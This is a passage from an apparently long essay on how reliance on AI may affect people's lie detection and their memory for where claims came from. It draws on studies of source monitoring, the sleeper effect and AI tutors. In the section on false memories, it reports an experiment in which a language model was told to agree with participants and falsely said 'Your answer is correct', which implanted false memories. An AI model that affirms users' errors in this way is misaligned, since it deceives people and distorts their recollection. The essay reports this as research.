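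The finding that people gave up may be the more relevant one for vigilance. Checking a stranger's story is usually optional and often tedious, so someone who has become less willing to work at a problem might not check it, even if she could spot the falsehood by trying. The experiments did not test this. They also measured performance within minutes of the AI being removed, and participants' persistence might have recovered by the next day.

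Other results are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it, with no detectable loss or gain in their later skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But people chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles hard had more reason to, so the difference may not be an effect of using AI.

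Workers sometimes keep what they learned from an AI. Tsipursky also describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose AI suggested replies during conversations. When the system went down, agents who had used it kept some of their productivity gains. They had seen how customers reacted to each reply, but a person who accepts an AI's verdict on a headline usually gets no such feedback.

### Whether catching liars is a skill that practice maintains

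Lack of practice can weaken a skill only if practice was maintaining it, which is doubtful for catching liars. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, police officers, judges and others who deal with liars at work were no more accurate than other people, despite having far more practice than most. However, they probably often didn't learn whether they had been right.

Training helps a little. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training improved accuracy on lies by about 0.42 standard deviations but hardly changed accuracy on truths, which suggests that people became better at telling lies from truths, not just more suspicious. Training worked best when it taught people what to listen for in a speaker's words. Training that relied on feedback had only a small effect.

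Feedback does little to improve lie detection in training courses, so the scattered feedback of daily life probably doesn't maintain much of the skill either. This counts against the idea that the skill fades from lack of practice. Knowledge about lies seems to matter more than practice. A person who has heard how a particular fraud works can recognise it without having practised on one.

People also have little skill to lose when they can judge a stranger only by words and manner. The average judge in Bond and DePaulo's data catches 47% of lies and mistakes 39% of truths for lies. If she lost all ability to tell them apart but still called 39% of statements lies, she would catch 39% of lies by chance, eight fewer in every hundred. She could lose much more where she now relies on knowledge, such as what a fair price is or how a bank normally contacts its customers.

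Yamagishi, who found that trusting people were the best at working out whom to trust, gave a different reason why people might lose their ability to judge strangers. He distinguished trust from assurance, which people have when the situation gives others a reason to behave well, as in a close-knit group that would find out and exclude a cheat. People with assurance can cooperate safely without judging anyone's character. Yamagishi argued that people who live mostly in such secure relationships have less need and fewer chances to learn to judge outsiders. He thought this helped explain why Japanese people in his surveys expressed less trust in people in general than Americans did.

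A reliable AI could provide similar security. Someone whose AI reads every contract and checks every seller can deal with strangers without working out whether they are honest. On Yamagishi's account, she would then get worse at judging them, much as the erosion view predicts. But she would also become warier of strangers when she had to deal with them alone, while most versions of the erosion view predict that she would become more trusting.

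The two changes could hide each other. Suppose her d′ falls from 1 to 0.5 and her wariness lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0. She will still catch 69% of lies, but she will reject 50% of truths instead of 31%. An experiment that counted only the lies she missed would miss the harm.

Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, tested a related prediction by showing people videos of job interviews in which some of the applicants had lied. People who thought others were generally trustworthy were better at detecting the lies, although most people would expect the opposite. This agrees with Yamagishi's finding. But Carter and Weber did not measure how secure people's lives were or how much experience they had with strangers, so their result supports the link between trust and skill but does not test the part of the theory that would apply to AI. Police officers are also no better than other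 people at detecting lies, which is odd if experience matters as much as Yamagishi thought.

### AI that asks and AI that tells

AI might do less harm to people's skills if it made them think instead of giving them answers. Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers on the month-long study, told MIT News that AI that gives people the answer is more likely to foster reliance, while AI that asks questions is better at getting them to learn. The best evidence for this is the school experiment, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the tools at random. Students who used the guided tutor avoided the loss that the answer-giving chatbot caused, but they didn't gain anything in the exam, despite doing far better in practice. The experiment also compared whole tools, so we can't tell from it how much the tutor's questions contributed.

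The evidence from the month-long study is only correlational. Rani and colleagues had another language model label the strategies the chatbot used in each conversation. Guiding questions, such as asking which details a person could verify, were correlated with lower accuracy on fabricated items during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy without AI afterwards (0.29). The second correlation was barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested many strategies, so one result of this size could easily arise by chance. Judging by their counts, that correlation also rests on 48 cases, only eight of which lacked guiding questions.

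However, people tended to judge less well on their own after the chatbot had asked how confident they were. The correlation was −0.42, the strongest found after AI use. Perhaps the question made people doubt sound judgments, or perhaps the chatbot asked it more often when people were already struggling.

The share of the chatbot's messages that contained probing questions also fell during the study, from about 36% at week 0 to about 25% in the later sessions. If these questions protect people's judgment, asking fewer of them could have contributed to the decline, and a chatbot that kept asking might have done better. Nobody assigned the questions at random, so this is a guess.

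The fractions experiments show how misleading such comparisons can be. In the second one, people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had used it for hints. Hints may preserve skill, but the 11-point gap could also reflect differences between the people who chose each approach. There was a similar gap between two groups that had not used AI. People who had access to it but said they had not used it at all solved 89%, while people who never had access solved 77%. That gap probably reflects who chose to ignore the AI. The groups had similar scores before the experiment, but on only three easy problems, which would not reveal much about their ability or determination.

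Rani and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Danry and others, in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI turned its explanations into questions. This shows that questions can improve judgment while people are using the AI. A proper test of lasting skill would randomly assign people to a questioning AI, an answering AI or no AI, then test how well they judged new claims alone some weeks later.

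Even if questions protect people's judgment, many users may not want them. In the second fractions experiment, 61% of people who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, although they earned nothing extra for getting the problems right. Someone checking whether a message supposedly from her bank is genuine has a better reason to want a quick answer. If the message is a fraud, a chatbot that asked her what she thought might leave her worse off.

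## Whether people remember which claims came from an AI

Someone can judge every source correctly at the time and still trust the wrong claims later if she forgets who made them. After a month, she may remember that grapefruit interferes with one of her pills but not whether an AI or a neighbour told her. Knowing how reliable each of them is then won't help her judge the claim.

### How people work out where a memory came from

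Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the memory processes by which people judge where a remembered claim came from. The standard account is Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993). In an encyclopedia entry with the same title, Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain that a memory typically has no label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's qualities. Memories of things they saw tend to have more visual and spatial detail, while memories of things they imagined contain more traces of the effort of imagining them. These qualities overlap, so people make mistakes. After hearing "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", they may falsely remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it.

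People usually make these inferences quickly, but they reason more carefully when a mistake would matter. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town. When a memory has too little detail to indicate its source, people guess, influenced by their expectations about each source.

Johnson and Mitchell add that people confuse sources more often when their attention was divided or when the sources are similar. An AI user should therefore seldom confuse a typed answer with something a neighbour told her, but more often confuse two chatbots, or an AI summary with the web page listed below it.

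### What forgetting does to trust

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and an acquaintance 70%, and each supplied half the claims a person has heard on some subject. When she remembers the source of a claim, she believes it to the degree that the source deserves. When she has forgotten, she gives it the average credence, 82.5%. If she remembers the source half the time, her average belief in each source's claims is

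acquaintance: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 82.5% = about 76%

AI: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 82.5% = about 89%

Forgetting where claims came from raises her belief in the weaker source's claims and lowers her belief in the stronger source's. The gap between them falls from 25 points to 12.5. Her average belief across all the claims is still 82.5%, so she hasn't become more trusting overall.

She would believe the acquaintance even more if the AI supplied most of what she hears. If nine in ten claims came from the AI, she would be 92.5% confident in a claim whose source she had forgotten, and about 81% confident, on average, in the acquaintance's claims. Her opinion of the acquaintance would be the same as before, though an observer might think she had learned to expect truth from everyone, as people did in the headline experiments.

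All this assumes that people judge a claim afresh from what they remember of its source. If they decided how far to believe the claim when they heard it, and remembered that decision, forgetting the source would do no harm. Forgetting also matters only for claims people use later. A phone fraudster wants a card number during the call, while the target still knows that a stranger is asking. The greater risk is from false news, gossip and weaker chatbots' answers, which people may repeat or act on weeks later.

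### Memory for AI and human sources

In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of forty solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with half the ideas and half the sentences. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones, and said whether they had produced each idea and its wording alone or with AI. They correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences.

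Some of those answers were lucky guesses. A statistical model that separates memory from guessing estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognised. In the example, those rates would shrink the 25-point gap to about 10 points for ideas and 16 for sentences.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
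|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These estimates show that people were worst at remembering the source of ideas they had got with the AI's help and then put into their own words. They mostly thought these ideas were their own, and their average confidence was still 80 out of 100. This mistake was partly due to the test, which showed people the sentence but not the original idea. Someone who recognised her own writing would naturally think the idea was hers too. But people also rewrite chatbots' answers in ordinary life, such as in emails to colleagues. A claim that someone has rewritten may come to seem like something she has always known, and she would then trust it as much as her own knowledge.

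The participants were distinguishing the AI's work from their own, whereas in the flattening example people must distinguish an AI from another person. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Who—or What—Told You?*. They told 101 German speakers to imagine researching for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia. After another task, the participants took a surprise test on where each statement had appeared.

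They remembered the statements well, with an estimated 79% chance of truly recognising one, but they hardly ever remembered the website. When they didn't, they had an estimated zero chance of remembering that it was an AI site, and a 12% chance of remembering that it was a human one. If memory were this poor in the flattening example, the person would believe the acquaintance's claims at about 81% and the AI's at about 84%, so she would trust the two almost equally.

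That is probably close to the worst case. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may never have paid attention to the sources. Participants had not chosen the websites or asked the questions, while someone who types a question into a chatbot and waits for the answer has more to help them remember where it came from. Still, people often read without noticing the source. Gierth and Bromme found that many participants could not name a tweeter's profession minutes later. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 58.5% of readers whose text had an AI label later said that it had given no source. Only about a third noticed a source and correctly identified it as AI.

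People remember the source much better after a conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who chatted with a labelled AI recalled the label. They took the test straight after the conversation and had to remember only one source, so their task was far easier than sorting 84 facts.

*Source memory for advertisements* found that participants remembered the sources of advertising claims poorly. They showed no reliable advantage in remembering untrustworthy sources, even though forgetting a liar is dangerous. For plausible claims, they remembered the trustworthy source better than the untrustworthy one.

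### Knowing the source without using it

Forgetting that a claim came from an AI changes how much people believe it only if knowing the source affected their belief. In the chatbot experiment, support for a policy rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the AI label and by 12.6 among those who did not. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI or a human expert had written it. Of those given a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded people.

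Both experiments used policy arguments, which readers can weigh for themselves. The source should matter more when the claim is a bare fact, such as the dose of a drug, because readers have much less to go on. But *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar result for a misleading article. In two experiments with 1,223 people, the article influenced people's reasoning both when the researchers attributed it to an AI and when they attributed it to a human. Lowering people's trust in AI-generated information beforehand did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

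These results cast some doubt on the view that people are protected by keeping track of how reliable each source is. Someone may correctly rate one source as less reliable than another and still be about equally persuaded by both, even while she remembers which source made which claim.

### False memories after talking to a chatbot

People can also mistake what a chatbot told them for something they saw. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A control group answered no questions about it. The rest answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, such as one about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. They answered on a form, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a language model that the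 researchers had told to agree with participants' answers and elaborate on them.

| Group | False memories straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the language model lasted, but after a week the gap between its group and the control group had fallen from about 26 points to 16 because the control group made more errors. The model had also told people "Your answer is correct" when they were mistaken, which a reliable AI would not do. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes a later experiment that used an article instead of a video. Misleading conversations about the article produced false memories and made people less confident of what they remembered correctly, though the researchers tested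 only immediate recall.

Researchers often explain such errors as failures of source monitoring, as *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* does for misleading information in general. On this explanation, the witness remembers the car but forgets that it came from the question. Chan and colleagues report no test of whether participants thought they had seen the car or merely believed the chatbot. A witness who trusted the "AI police chatbot" more than her own memory would give the same answer even if she remembered that the car came from the question. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to ask witnesses where they got each detail.

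### When a discredited claim recovers

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted, for instance because they distrusted its source. Researchers first described it after showing American soldiers a propaganda film during the Second World War. The film's effect on opinions was greater after nine weeks than after five days. Researchers initially proposed that people forgot the source but remembered the message. Later experiments found that people could still name the source, so researchers proposed instead that the link between source and message had weakened.

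*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results. The influence of messages from credible sources fell over time by 0.21 standard deviations, while agreement with discounted messages rose by 0.08. The two converged, as flattening predicts. But agreement rose just as much among people who had seen no message, so on average there was no sleeper effect in the strict sense. Ordinary forgetting probably explains some of the fall for credible sources, since messages with no stated source also lost influence.

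A clear sleeper effect appeared only when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and had the ability and motivation to think about the message. Their agreement then rose over time by about 0.25 standard deviations. When people knew beforehand that the source was untrustworthy, agreement did not rise. They may have discounted the claims as they read them and remembered that lower level of belief, in which case forgetting the source later would change little. People usually know they are talking to a salesman or a chatbot before they hear any claims, so they should be fairly well protected against this effect.

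People may be less protected when they use AI to check what others say, because the correction then comes after the claim. Someone who reads a post and then learns from a chatbot that it is false might remember the post better than the correction weeks later. Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement with a message rose over time by 0.22 standard deviations when a disclaimer followed it, although none of those experiments used AI. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues lasted two months, which suggests that corrections can last when they include reasons.

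Whether forgetting causes the effect is still uncertain. Across eleven sets of results, the effect was larger where fewer people remembered the reason for doubt. But *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) describes five experiments by Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues that fit this explanation less well. Chinese participants at first doubted headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!", but believed them more after two weeks or 54 days. In one experiment, belief rose even among people reminded of the original wording. Repetition also raises belief, so simply seeing the claims a second time may have had this effect.

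### Telling forgetting from a loss of vigilance

Forgetting where claims came from can raise belief in an unreliable source, as a general loss of vigilance would, but the two should differ in when the rise appears and in how they affect belief in the reliable source. The table continues the example and adds a person who remembers every source but has become less vigilant towards people. Her figure of 76% is chosen to match the one in the example.

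| When researchers ask | Forgets half her sources: acquaintance | Forgets half her sources: AI | Less vigilant: acquaintance | Less vigilant: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she hears the claim | 70% | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| A month later | 76% | 89% | 76% | 95% |
| A month later, with the source named | 70% | 95% | 76% | 95% |

If a test asked only about the acquaintance's claims after a month, the result would be 76% for both the forgetful person and the less vigilant one. Researchers could tell them apart by also asking about the AI's claims, or by asking immediately instead of after a month. They could also ask which source made each claim and look only at the claims attributed correctly. The forgetful person would believe those to the right degree, while the less vigilant one would still believe the acquaintance too readily.

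The simplest test is to remind people of the source, which Kelman and Hovland tried in 1953. According to Kumkale and Albarracín's figures, agreement with a distrusted source fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded of the source and rose by 0.11 among those who weren't. Both changes were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Zhou's result is a reason for caution in interpreting this test, because a belief that survives a reminder may have become detached from its source without the person becoming less vigilant in general.

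Forgetting sources can also look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the person in the example judges claims by source alone and accepts any she thinks at least 80% likely to be true. At first she accepts everything from the AI and nothing from the acquaintance, so she rejects 86% of all the falsehoods and 42% of the truths. Once she has forgotten where half the claims came from, she also accepts the acquaintance's claims whose source she has forgotten, because she now thinks they are 82.5% likely to be true. She then rejects 43% of the falsehoods and 21% of the truths. A researcher would calculate that her d′ had halved, from about 1.3 to 0.6, even though she could judge a new claim from either source as well as before.
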